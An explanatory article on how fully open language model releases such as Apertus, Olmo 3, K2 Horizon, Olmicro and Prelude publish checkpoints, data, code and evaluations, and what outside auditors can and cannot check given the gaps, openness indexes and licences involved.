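# Releasing evaluation suites, checkpoints and training code so that outsiders can audit language models

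## What an audit of a language model is, and what a developer can publish for it

A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. The companies behind the most capable models keep the weights private and sell access through an interface. Other developers publish the weights but hold back the data and code that produced them. A smaller group publishes nearly everything. It includes the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, which develop the Apertus models, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute that develops the Olmo models. Their releases contain the weights, copies of the model from earlier in training, the training data, the code and the tests. The Apertus team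 presents this openness partly as a means of audit.

### What counts as an audit

In an audit of a language model, a party independent of the developer uses evidence to test whether a stated claim is true or a stated criterion is met, and reports the result. This is similar to a financial audit, in which outside accountants check a company's published accounts against its records.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, sets a strict standard for independence. Some companies have an internal audit department that is partly separate from the product teams. The paper argues that such a department is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance, and points to the poor record, in other industries, of companies "checking their own homework".

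The claim or criterion gives the auditor something to test. Claims come from the developer. For example, in *Apertus*, the technical report on the first Apertus models, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) state that they excluded every document whose owner had opted out of AI crawling through robots.txt, the file in which a website's operator lists what automated crawlers may fetch. An outsider with the data could check that. Criteria come from outside the developer, such as from a law, an industry standard or a published norm. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use both, because a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" gives an auditor very little to verify. An audit can involve verification, their term for confirming a specific claim, or evaluation, their term for measuring or describing a property of a system.

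The evidence in an audit may be the model's replies, its weights, or records of how the developer built it. The report should give the audit's scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and how much confidence a reader can place in those conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also ask for enough documentation that a second auditor could repeat the work.

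A developer's own benchmark run lacks several of these parts. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and the developer chooses which benchmarks to run, how to word the prompts, what settings to use and which scores to publish. For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 96.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems. That score is the developer's claim, and an outsider who downloads the model and runs MATH has made an evaluation. The evaluation becomes an audit once the outsider compares the new score with the 96.2, works out whether a difference in settings could explain any gap, and publishes the answer.

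The developer's figures still have value, because the developer knows far more about the model than anyone else does. But according to Brundage and colleagues, insiders usually have access and lack credibility, while the reverse is true of outsiders. A developer can narrow that gap by publishing the training pipeline, which gives outsiders much of the access that insiders have.

### How a model is built, and what each stage leaves behind

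The training pipeline is the data, code, settings and sequence of stages that turn random weights into a finished model. Most developers use the same main stages, though the details differ.

**Pretraining** comes first and uses by far the most data. The training program shows the model text, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual token, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, up to 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3 and 15 trillion for the first Apertus models. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps running averages for each weight. Resuming a run exactly where it stopped requires these averages (the optimizer state) as well as the weights. At intervals the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

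**Mid-training** continues the same process on a smaller, more selective set of data. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens aimed at code, mathematics and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion more, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text the model can handle. The current Apertus models have a similar stage called the "cooldown", in which the weight adjustments get smaller while the data improve. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists the text mixture by source and reports that code and mathematics together rise from about 15% of the text to about 41% when the cooldown begins.

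These two stages produce the base model. Recent base models are trained on more than ordinary web text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into mid-training, and Xu and colleagues put about 3 billion tokens of instruction-style data into the cooldown. An auditor who finds an assistant-like habit in a base model therefore cannot assume that it came from web text.

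**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) is the first stage of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Training on example conversations adjusts the model to make the example replies more likely. The text part of the Apertus 1.5 set holds about 3.7 million examples, and the phrase "example conversations" leaves out much of how the set was built. Xu and colleagues first trained an auxiliary version of their smaller model, which has 8 billion weights, and had it attempt selected prompts with checkable answers eight times each. If it succeeded at least once, the prompt stayed in the set without worked reasoning. If it failed all eight times, they attached a verified chain of reasoning written by other developers' models. Neither finished model inherits weights from the auxiliary one, but its failures determined which of these prompts came with reasoning.

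**Preference training** uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the common method, training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Another language model often marks the better reply, using a written scoring guide.

In **reinforcement learning**, the model writes its own replies instead of learning from example replies, and the training program rewards the good ones. When a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, divides the work between a generator, which produces the replies, and a trainer, which computes the weight updates from them. The generator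 takes most of the time and energy.

Developers choose the order of the later training stages. Olmo 3 goes from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 puts reinforcement learning before DPO, and its smaller model then gets a further stage of training towards a published charter of principles. A model's name can also mislead readers about how it was trained. Olmo 3 Instruct answers without first writing out its reasoning, but *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* records that it was also fine-tuned on reasoning examples, because this improved its mathematics and code.

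Every stage leaves artifacts, meaning anything produced while building the model that the developer could publish.

| Stage | What goes in | Artifacts it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books, code and other documents | Data, filtering and deduplication code, training code and settings, logs of the prediction error, checkpoints, optimizer states |
| Mid-training | Smaller, selected datasets; long documents | Further datasets and checkpoints, results of the trial runs that decided the mixture, the base model |
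| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations | The conversations, the scripts and prompts that generated them, a checkpoint |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse replies | The pairs, the larger pool of scored replies, the scoring guide, a checkpoint |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with a way to score the answer | The prompts, the checking code, the model's sampled replies and their rewards, logs, a checkpoint |

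The word "data" in the first row covers both what Ettinger and colleagues call the pool and what they call the mix. The pool is all the cleaned text they had available, and the mix is the tokens they trained the model on, in which some documents may appear several times and others never. An auditor who wants to know which text the model was trained on needs the mix.

Testing runs alongside all five stages and also produces artifacts. An evaluation suite is a set of tests together with the prompts, settings and scoring code needed to run them. The evaluation harness is the software that sends the questions to the model and scores the replies. The most detailed test artifacts are the per-item outputs, which are the recorded reply and score for each question. An average such as 96.2 summarizes them.

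### Open-weight and fully open models

An open-weight model has finished weights that anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. A fully open model also comes with its training data or a recipe for rebuilding it, and with its code, checkpoints and evaluations. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, most models that people call open are only open-weight, and their developers often disclose little about the training data beyond the number of tokens. Some developers also withhold intermediate models. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, a strong Chinese open-weight model, has no published base model, so outsiders cannot compare it before and after post-training.

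Missing training data can undermine research that otherwise looks sound. Several groups ran reinforcement learning on open-weight models and found that rewards unrelated to the right answer improved scores about as much as correct rewards did. Ettinger and colleagues connect such results to contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. A contaminated model may need only a little more training to reproduce the answers. Outsiders who have only the weights cannot search the training data for test questions. Ai2 published a separate reinforcement-learning dataset, cleaned of overlap with the earlier training data, partly so that researchers could run these experiments without this doubt.

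Models can be open to different degrees, and the terms for this are used loosely. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* explains "open source" as public weights, public training code and public *information about* the training data. That is enough for many users, but the dataset itself is much more useful to an auditor, who can treat it as evidence rather than as one more claim to test. Xu and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires opening the weights, data, code, recipes and values. By values they mean the charter that guides the model's behaviour, which gives outsiders a written criterion to test the model against.

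### Four kinds of access

Writers on AI auditing sort evidence by how far into the system the auditor can see. Brundage and colleagues use four categories:

- **Black-box access**: the auditor sends inputs to the system and studies the outputs.
- **Gray-box access**: the auditor also gets a partial view of the workings, such as the model's written reasoning, the probabilities behind its choice of words, or some of its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer).
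- **White-box access**: the auditor has the weights, the architecture and all the activations.
- **Outside-the-box access**: the auditor has material from around the model, including training data, training details, source code, documentation, logs and the organization's own records.

Black-, gray- and white-box access are cumulative, so an auditor with the weights can do everything that an auditor with an interface can. Outside-the-box access is separate. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and matched each kind of access to the techniques it permits. In its scheme, an auditor needs outside-the-box access to examine the training data and the developer's methods, even with the weights in hand, but cannot query the model with the data and documents alone. The boundaries are a little unsettled, since Casper and colleagues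 count fine-tuning (further training by the auditor to bring out hidden abilities) as white-box work, while Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes the range of access by how close each level brings an auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving cost aside. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because only the trained model gives concrete evidence about the system under audit. Code and data show how a developer could have built a model, so an auditor needs access to the model as well.

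Publishing the weights therefore gives everyone black-, gray- and white-box access. A full release adds much of the outside-the-box access that evaluators of the leading companies' closed models seldom get, but not minutes, decision records or interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues designed their scheme for closed models and for auditors who work under contract with non-public information, and say that only part of it applies to open weights. An auditor of a public release needs no invitation and can publish without the developer's consent, but has no right to ask for anything more.

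*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) uses public records to trace the datasets, models and other artifacts that contributed, directly or indirectly, to several releases. It finds 409 such artifacts for Olmo 3 Instruct, in chains up to eight steps long. An auditor could hardly have compiled this list by questioning the finished model. The count is a lower bound, because the tracing stops wherever an upstream artifact has no published documentation.

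### The claim behind the Apertus release

In the abstract of the first Apertus report, Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they publish every scientific product of the project under a permissive licence (one that allows reuse with few conditions), including the training code, tests, checkpoints and data preparation scripts, "enabling transparent audit and extension". In the introduction, they write of audits at every step of development, from changes in the pretraining data to instruction-tuning and alignment. They left the sentence about audits out of the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, published in July 2026, but Xu and colleagues kept the aim in October 2026, when they wrote that readers can trace every claim in the Apertus 1.5 report to released artifacts.

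"Enabling" an audit means only making one possible, whether or not anyone carries it out. The Apertus claim also lists four different artifacts as if they were equally useful for an audit. An auditor would use a data preparation script and a checkpoint from the middle of training to answer different questions, and may be unable to answer some questions about a model from any of the published files. The claim therefore leaves open what each artifact lets an auditor do, which artifacts matter most, and what an auditor can't learn from a published pipeline.

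## What fully open releases contain in practice

Developers have published training records in this much detail only since 2023. That year EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia, a family of sixteen models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained them all on public text in the same order and saved checkpoints during training, so researchers could compare what small and large models had learned from the same data. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, researchers have used Pythia to study how models memorize text and develop new abilities. But Pythia is now dated. Its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and can process only 2,048 tokens at a time.

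LLM360, a project of the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI and industry partners, followed in December 2023. It added the training logs and the data in the order used for training, and argued that open models should normally come with such a complete record. Ai2's first OLMo, released in February 2024, added the evaluation code and a much bigger pretraining dataset, Dolma, with the tools for building it. In May 2024, LLM360 applied its approach to a much larger model. *Introducing K2-65B* (LLM360, 2024) presents this model as the first fully reproducible one to outperform Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B.

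### Five current releases

Ai2 has since released Olmo 3 and Olmicro. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of MBZUAI, released K2 Horizon, and OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that the European Union co-funds, released Prelude 9B. Apertus 1.5 is the current Swiss release. All these developers call their models "fully open", but they define the term slightly differently. Ettinger and colleagues use it for models whose data, code and weights are public when they compare Olmo 3 with other models. They aim to publish more than that themselves, releasing the whole "model flow", which is every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency behind a model. IFM follows LLM360's definition, which includes logs and checkpoints, and the Apertus team also want the model's values written down.

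The table is based on the developers' own lists, and its information on K2 Horizon is as of November 2026. A dash means that the developer's summary of the release does not include the item.

| | Olmo 3 (November 2025) | K2 Horizon (September 2026) | Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) | Olmicro (30 November 2026) | Prelude 9B (2 December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Base, reasoning and chat models, 7B and 32B | Six models, 0.9B to 375B | Two models, 8B and 70B | Five base models, 275M to 2.7B | One base model; chat version to follow |
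| Checkpoints | From each stage | From each stage | One repository for each main post-training stage; earlier ones as branches | From all three stages | Throughout the main phase, and before and after the final phase |
| Data | Datasets for pretraining, mid-training and post-training | IFM's own pretraining data; pipelines for regenerating later data | Versioned list of public datasets; own fine-tuning and preference data | Training data | Main phase only; final phase to follow |
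| Code | Data processing, training, post-training | 17 repositories | 14 main repositories | Training code | Training code, settings, data tools |
| Logs | Base-model runs | 58 training runs | Results of data trials; main run — | — | Main run |
| Evaluations | Test suite and code | Harness and scores | Harnesses for text, images and audio | Results and test suite | Framework and scores |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 for the models | Apache 2.0; one dataset under CC BY 4.0 | Apache 2.0 for the models, after accepting a use policy | — | Apache 2.0 |

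Releases with similar entries in a row can still let an auditor study different things. Olmo 3, for instance, includes two models that allow an unusually clean before-and-after comparison. After the November launch, Ai2 resumed the reinforcement-learning run behind its 32B reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, making further passes over the same dataset, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B in December 2025. Ettinger and colleagues report that the new model, trained for longer but with no new data, gained more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of instruction-following. Because both models and the dataset are public, an outsider can investigate whether longer training on the same prompts explains the gain.

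Olmicro's main advantage to an auditor is its small size. Ai2 trained all five models with one recipe, and pretraining the smallest took about a day on a single machine with eight GPUs. A university group could repeat that run in full and compare the result with the published model. Even the largest, at 2.7 billion weights, took about a week on 16 such machines. However, Olmicro consists of base models, so auditors can't use it to study how an assistant learned to refuse a request or follow a system prompt.

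K2 Horizon has the largest inventory. The K2 Team's report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories for its six models. Four of the models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens of text with the same recipe. These include two pairs that received identical batches of data. If the two models in such a pair behave differently, an auditor can rule out the pretraining data as the cause.

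OpenEuroLLM began publishing Prelude before it had finished training the model. An early model card offers checkpoints from the unfinished run and links to its live logs. Each checkpoint comes with the model's completions of four simple sentences in each of 36 languages, as a quick check that it produces coherent text. Early publication helps auditors, though the card doesn't mention this, because anyone who copied the files at the time has a record that OpenEuroLLM can't revise. The data may also settle small inconsistencies in the documentation, such as the number of languages in the training data, which is 35 in OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, and 36 on the consortium's project page.

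### Apertus 1.5 in detail

Xu and colleagues divide the Apertus 1.5 release into models, code and datasets. The 8B model has five repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. One holds the base model, three hold the versions after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO), and the fifth holds the finished model. The 70B model has four, because its training ends with DPO. Other major checkpoints are available as branches (alternative versions) in the finished models' repositories.

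This arrangement lets an auditor run one test on successive versions and see where the result changed. It works especially well for the last step of the 8B model, because the only stage between the DPO version and the finished model is the team's training towards their published charter. An auditor can write test questions for a principle in the charter and measure how much that stage changed the answers. The 70B model never went through the charter stage, so an auditor can test it against the charter but can't isolate the effect in the same way. Fine-tuning on long documents, which Xu and colleagues describe as a separate stage, has no repository of its own, so an auditor who wants to study it has to look among the branches.

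The code includes forks (modified copies) of public projects. The team trained the models with a fork of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training very large models, and added support for images and audio. They also maintain a fork of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks. Auditors can compare each fork with the original project to find the lines the team changed, which saves a lot of reading. In the evaluation code, those lines are the natural place to look for unusual prompt wording or scoring.

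For the data, Xu and colleagues mostly point to datasets that other organizations host. They keep a public list of every dataset they used, with its exact version and licence. The version matters because maintainers correct and extend datasets, so two downloads under the same name can differ. The team also froze the list for each pretraining stage before that stage began. Their program uses the complete list to plan which documents to draw, so a late addition would have caused it to repeat or skip documents without warning. In principle, an auditor with the list, the same dataset versions and the code could work out which documents the model was trained on and when.

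The team hosts some data itself, including the fine-tuning conversations, the pool of scored replies and the preference pairs built from that pool. To be chosen for training, a new text source had to improve results in a small trial, in which it replaced 30% of the data in the last 10,000 of 50,000 training steps. The team published the trial results, so an auditor can check whether the sources in the final mixture passed.

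The Apertus documentation also shows what the claim about opt-outs covers. To honour a website's opt-out, the team need to know the page on which a text or image appeared. MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images, includes page addresses, and the team removed pages from domains known to have opted out, roughly 2% of the collection. A stricter rule, keeping only domains whose robots.txt files were in an existing database, would have discarded about 96%. Other image datasets record only where the image file was hosted, or just the name of another dataset, and the team noted that they could not filter these by domain. An auditor can therefore test whether the team excluded known opt-outs from sources with page addresses, which is a narrower claim than that no opted-out material was used in training.

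Apertus 1.5 continues the training of Apertus 1.0, so most of what the 1.5 models learned from text comes from data in the earlier release, and an audit of that data has to cover both releases. The published checkpoints also differ slightly from the ones the team trained. In the first stage of training, the models learned to predict image and audio tokens as well as text, but the team later removed the weights that produced the image and audio predictions. This doesn't affect the text predictions, but an outsider can't use the released files to repeat the first stage's measurements on images.

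### Where "fully open" has gaps

OpenEuroLLM's announcement describes Prelude as "fully open, end to end" and lists the training data among the released items. A footnote on the same page says the data for the last training phase, called annealing, is still being prepared. According to the early model card, that phase was meant to cover the final 238,476 of 1,192,093 training steps, at about 8.4 million tokens each, or about 2 trillion of the 10 trillion training tokens.

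An auditor can compare the checkpoints from before and after annealing to measure how the model changed over those 2 trillion tokens, but nobody outside the consortium can search the text that caused the change. This gap matters because developers often concentrate their most carefully selected material in the last phase, as the Apertus team did with code and mathematics. A search of the published 8 trillion tokens can prove contamination but cannot rule it out, because the model may have seen benchmark questions in the last phase. The gap should close when OpenEuroLLM publishes the remaining data, which it describes as "coming soon".

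K2 Horizon was also released in stages. When it launched in September 2026, MBZUAI (2026) announced that every model was "fully open, with weights, code, training data, and methodology". But according to the card for a compressed version of the largest model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, only the final checkpoint was out, and the other checkpoints, the data and the training code "will be released". A day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026, *K2 Horizon*) tried the links to the pretraining and mid-training datasets and got an access error from both. By November, the K2 Team had published the checkpoints, the code and the pretraining datasets they had built themselves.

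Some of K2 Horizon's data will probably remain outside the release, because the team trained on other organizations' public datasets and does not redistribute them. *K2-Horizon* lists these sources and the parts the team used, which total about 9.4 trillion tokens. The release also leaves out the multilingual text, about 1.9 trillion more tokens. Both figures count text the team prepared for the mixture, so they can't be used to work out its share of the actual training. If an original dataset is still online, an auditor can download it and select the same parts. The Hindi text is harder to reproduce because the team compiled it from several public corpora and smaller community datasets. An auditor would have to repeat that compilation and might not end up with the same documents.

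For mid-training and post-training, the K2 Team have published and documented each of the programs that generated the data, and they say outsiders can use them to regenerate it. The original set holds about 1.17 trillion tokens. A regenerated dataset will differ from the original because many of the programs use other developers' language models to write tasks and solutions, and a model's output usually varies each time. The team also made about 5 million requests to a web search service, whose results change as the web does. The programs are therefore good evidence of the method and the kinds of example it produces, but an auditor who wants to know whether a particular document or benchmark question was in the training data needs the original files.

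Apertus has a weaker form of the same problem. A version number tells an auditor which dataset to request, but the host has to keep that version available. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which the Apertus team downloaded the pictures. Anyone who follows those addresses a few years later will find that some pictures have changed or disappeared.

### How definitions and indexes score openness

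The best-known attempt to define "open" for AI is the Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. It is a pass-or-fail test of whether anyone can use, study, modify and share a system. For a system to pass, its developer must provide the model's parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the training data, including any that it cannot share, and say where others can obtain the public parts, but does not have to release the data itself.

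That compromise lets developers use material they could not lawfully publish, such as medical records, and the description helps someone who wants to build a similar model. It is less useful to an auditor because, as with K2 Horizon's recipe, a substantially equivalent dataset can't show what was in the original. Few developers seem to provide even the description. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in 2026 and found that none included the required data recipe.

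The Model Openness Framework, which White, Haddad and colleagues proposed in 2024, grades a release into one of three cumulative classes according to the parts it includes. The lowest class requires the final weights, the architecture and basic documentation under open licences. The middle class adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the top class adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and intermediate checkpoints. Of the measures described here, this one is closest to a list of what an auditor needs. On a plain reading, Prelude would miss the top class until its last dataset is released, which seems the right result for a contamination audit. But the framework only checks whether each part is present and how it is licensed. A release could meet every requirement even if its training code didn't produce the published weights, and it would take an audit to find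 that out.

Researchers at Radboud University run the European Open Source AI Index, which rates models on fourteen features as open, partly open or closed. They rate the data and weights of the base model separately from those of the finished model, so a developer can't hide undisclosed post-training data behind a well-documented base model. This matters to auditors because much of an assistant's behaviour comes from post-training. The index also gives credit for a scientific paper and for easy access through an interface, which are less useful to auditors, but it has no separate rating for intermediate checkpoints or training logs. Two releases could therefore get the same rating even if only one lets an auditor follow the model through training.

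The Foundation Model Transparency Index, maintained by a group led from Stanford University, scores companies on how much they disclose. Its 2025 edition applied 100 indicators to thirteen companies, none of which developed any of the five releases above. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and IBM came first with 95. Some indicators cover information that weights and code would not reveal, such as how people use the model. But companies earn most of their points for statements that outsiders may be unable to check.

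None of these measures was designed to predict how much an auditor could find out, and a single score probably couldn't, because the ranking of releases depends on the question. An auditor checking whether a base model saw a benchmark's questions would currently do better with Olmicro than with Prelude, whose data is missing 2 trillion tokens. If the question is what happened on a particular day of training, Prelude's public logs may matter more than the missing data.

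## What licences and laws allow an auditor to do

An auditor who can download a file does not automatically have the right to use it. Copyright law generally reserves copying, adapting and distributing a work to its owner, so most steps of an audit need either a licence or a legal exception. An auditor may want to:

- copy the weights, code and data to another machine
- run the model and the code
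- modify them, for example by fine-tuning the model
- publish outputs, such as the replies that support a finding
- redistribute an altered model or an extract of the data, so that a second auditor can repeat the work

### What five licences permit

Apache 2.0 and MIT were written for software, though developers now use them for weights and datasets too. Ai2 releases its Dolma pretraining data under ODC-BY, a licence for databases. The Linux Foundation published OpenMDW in 2025 to cover a model and everything released with it in one short text. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, grants broad rights but prohibits specific uses.

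| | Apache 2.0 | MIT | ODC-BY | OpenMDW | OpenRAIL-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and run | Yes | Yes | Copying and searching a database | Yes | Yes, except for forbidden uses |
| Modify | Yes | Yes | Yes, for databases | Yes | Yes, except for forbidden uses |
| Publish outputs | No mention | No mention | Credit the database in works made from its contents | Expressly unrestricted | Allowed, but forbidden uses still apply |
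| Redistribute an altered model | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changed files | Include the licence and copyright notice | Does not cover models | Include the licence, keep notices | As Apache 2.0, and bind recipients to the same restrictions |
| Redistribute a data extract | As for a model | As for a model | Include the licence or a link, keep notices | As for a model | Does not cover training data |

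None of the five licences forbids testing a model or publishing unfavourable results. Some commercial database licences forbid publishing benchmark results without the vendor's consent, so it is worth checking any unfamiliar licence for such a clause.

OpenRAIL-M forbids some uses that an audit may require. One is generating personal information "that can be used to harm an individual". A privacy auditor may do this when testing whether a model repeats addresses or phone numbers from its training data, and the clause has no exception for research. The licence also asks users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model, which can complicate audits of earlier versions.

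OpenMDW is much more permissive, but anyone who sues claiming that the released materials infringe a patent or copyright loses all rights under the licence, unless the other side sued first. An author or publisher could therefore search a released dataset for their own books, but would lose permission to use the release if they then sued over them. Apache 2.0 has a narrower rule, under which a patent lawsuit ends only the patent rights.

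### Why one release carries several licences

A release usually combines material from many owners, and a developer can license only the rights it holds. The Apertus weights are licensed under Apache 2.0, for example, but the team's copy of lm-evaluation-harness derives from a project under the MIT licence. Xu and colleagues publish their fine-tuning conversations as a single dataset in which each component keeps the licence of its source. An auditor who wants to republish a sample of those conversations has to find out which component each one came from.

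For a dataset of web text, ODC-BY covers the rights in the database as a collection and leaves the copyright in each page with whoever wrote it. To copy and search the pages, an auditor usually has to rely on an exception to copyright. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets research organizations copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer for scientific research. It lets anyone else do so too, unless the owner has opted out. In the United States the usual argument is fair use, which courts decide case by case. These exceptions are a much weaker basis for republishing a large extract, so an auditor may do better to publish document identifiers and short quotations, which let others find the same text in the original dataset.

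A licence on the weights has the same limit. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) released the Tamil model described in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* under Apache 2.0. They explain that the licence covers their own rights in the weights and does not remove restrictions that may come from the training material. One of their datasets was a Tamil translation of Alpaca, Stanford University's instruction dataset. The translation's page lists its licence as GPL-3.0, which allows commercial use, but the original Alpaca licence does not. Text from some of their scanned books had also passed through two text-recognition tools whose terms restrict training on the output. This text made up less than 1% of the tokens in each stage of pretraining. The team asked both providers for permission but had not received it from either by 26 October 2026. They released the weights with a notice naming the material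 concerned.

Some argue that training on a dataset does not make the model a copy or an adapted version of the data, though they acknowledge that the law is unsettled. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. But the same month, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because they did not store the photographs.

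Another developer faced a similar problem and decided not to release the model's weights. *Enemray* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a language model for Hassaniya, the variety of Arabic spoken in Mauritania. The model builds on Google's Gemma 4 E4B, whose Apache 2.0 licence would have allowed Ahmed to publish the result, but the fine-tuning data was an obstacle. Two of the datasets, Alexandria and PALM, allow only non-commercial use, and Alexandria also requires users to agree to this before they get access. Other sources stated no licence. Ahmed concluded that releasing the weights would require permission from the rights holders. The next version will replace the restricted data with locally sourced text.

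Enemray's results are therefore hard to audit. Ahmed reports that it translates from English into Hassaniya better than any of the five systems compared with it, scoring 12.6 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations, against 8.8 for the unmodified Gemma model. The test came from Alexandria, which also supplied some of the training data. Auditors have neither the training mixture nor the model, so they can't repeat the test or check whether its data overlaps with the training data. Agaram can be partly audited. Anyone can test its weights, but Kumaresan and colleagues withheld the training corpus because some sources do not allow redistribution, so outsiders can't repeat the team's searches for test questions in it.

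The Apertus team tried to avoid this problem by checking licences before training. Xu and colleagues excluded data limited to non-commercial or research use, as well as data under share-alike terms, which require anyone who adapts the material to pass it on under the same licence. Some medical and satellite-image collections combined datasets with different terms, so the team approved individual datasets or records instead of whole collections. Their public list of datasets records these decisions, so an auditor can check each one against the source's terms.

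### The Apertus download and its use policy

To download the Apertus weights from the official pages, users must first accept an acceptable-use policy as well as the Apache 2.0 licence. According to Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, clicking "Agree" confirms that they accept both and shares their email address and username with the developers. Xu and colleagues say this step records users' assent and lets the team send them updates. The separate versions from each stage of post-training require the same step.

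The gate lets the developer see who has downloaded the model, which could discourage an auditor who wants to work anonymously. It may also create a contract. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights, since an automatic process produces them. If it doesn't, nobody needs a copyright licence to copy them, but a contract could still bind the person who clicked to accept its terms. How far such contracts can be enforced is also uncertain. The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that enforcing many of them would be hard.

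Under the policy for the first Apertus models, users agree to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless ETH Zurich and EPFL" against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. A member of the Open Source Initiative's forum wrote there that this could be a restriction beyond those in Apache 2.0. As of June 2026, nobody had replied.

The objection seems right. Apache 2.0 requires users to indemnify the developers only if they redistribute the work and choose to offer a warranty or accept extra liability, whereas the Apertus clause covers any use. If an auditor published a false statement that the model made about a real person, and that person sued the two universities, the clause on its face would make the auditor responsible for the universities' costs. State law prevents many American public universities from agreeing to such terms, so some academic auditors may be unable to accept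 them. Apertus 1.5 has a separate policy, so auditors would need to check whether the same clause applies.

Another post in the thread points out that the policy may not follow the model. Someone who has accepted it can redistribute the weights under Apache 2.0, and the recipients then have to comply only with Apache 2.0, though the policy may still bind the person who passed them on. People who republish Apertus have handled this in different ways. *Apertus 8B 2509 ungated* offers a first-generation model without the download gate, which its page calls "privacy-violating", but reproduces the policy. *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only conversion of the newer model, keeps the gate and grants access automatically. An auditor who gets the weights from either page should compare the files with the official ones before attributing any result to Apertus, although some differences are expected in the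 text-only conversion.

The card also strongly advises users to download new weights every six months, because the developers handle requests to delete personal data by updating their data filters and releasing new weights. An auditor has to keep the version they tested, or nobody can repeat the audit. But those weights may still reproduce information that someone asked the developers to remove, which is a good reason to store them securely and not republish them.

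### How far to trust a licence label

Many auditors will look only at the licence label on a model's page. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested whether such labels come with the documents the licences require in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. They use "permissive washing" to mean labelling something as free to use without including those documents.

They traced 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset to a model trained on it and an application that used the model. The chains involved 3,338 datasets and 6,664 models on Hugging Face, and 28,516 applications on GitHub. For the first check, they kept the chains in which the dataset, model and application were all labelled Apache 2.0, MIT or BSD-3-Clause. They then looked for the licence text and a copyright notice naming the rights holder.

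| | Items checked | Licence text missing | Copyright notice missing | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 96.5% | 97.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 95.8% | 95.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 8.1% | 23.6% | 74.2% |

The second check took the few datasets and models that had both documents and looked at whether the models and applications that used them kept their copyright notices. Only 16 of 58 dataset-to-model links (28%) preserved the dataset's notice, and only 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (6%) preserved the model's.

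Large organizations did even worse. Only seven (1.5%) of 462 datasets and models from fifteen prominent organizations had both documents. Ai2 was one of only three organizations that included any licence texts, and it included them for about 5% of its items. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the websites' design explains much of the gap, since GitHub users expect a licence file, while on Hugging Face the licence is mainly a label in the model's description.

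The models in the 96% may still be legal to use. The search could miss licence texts in unusual places, and it found about 94% of the relevant files in a validation sample. The study covered only models whose creators had named their training data, so its sample may be unrepresentative. Jewitt and colleagues note that they are not lawyers and describe the permission as ambiguous when the text is missing. A label that the developer chose is still good evidence of what the developer intended, and the developer would probably struggle to sue an auditor for relying on it.

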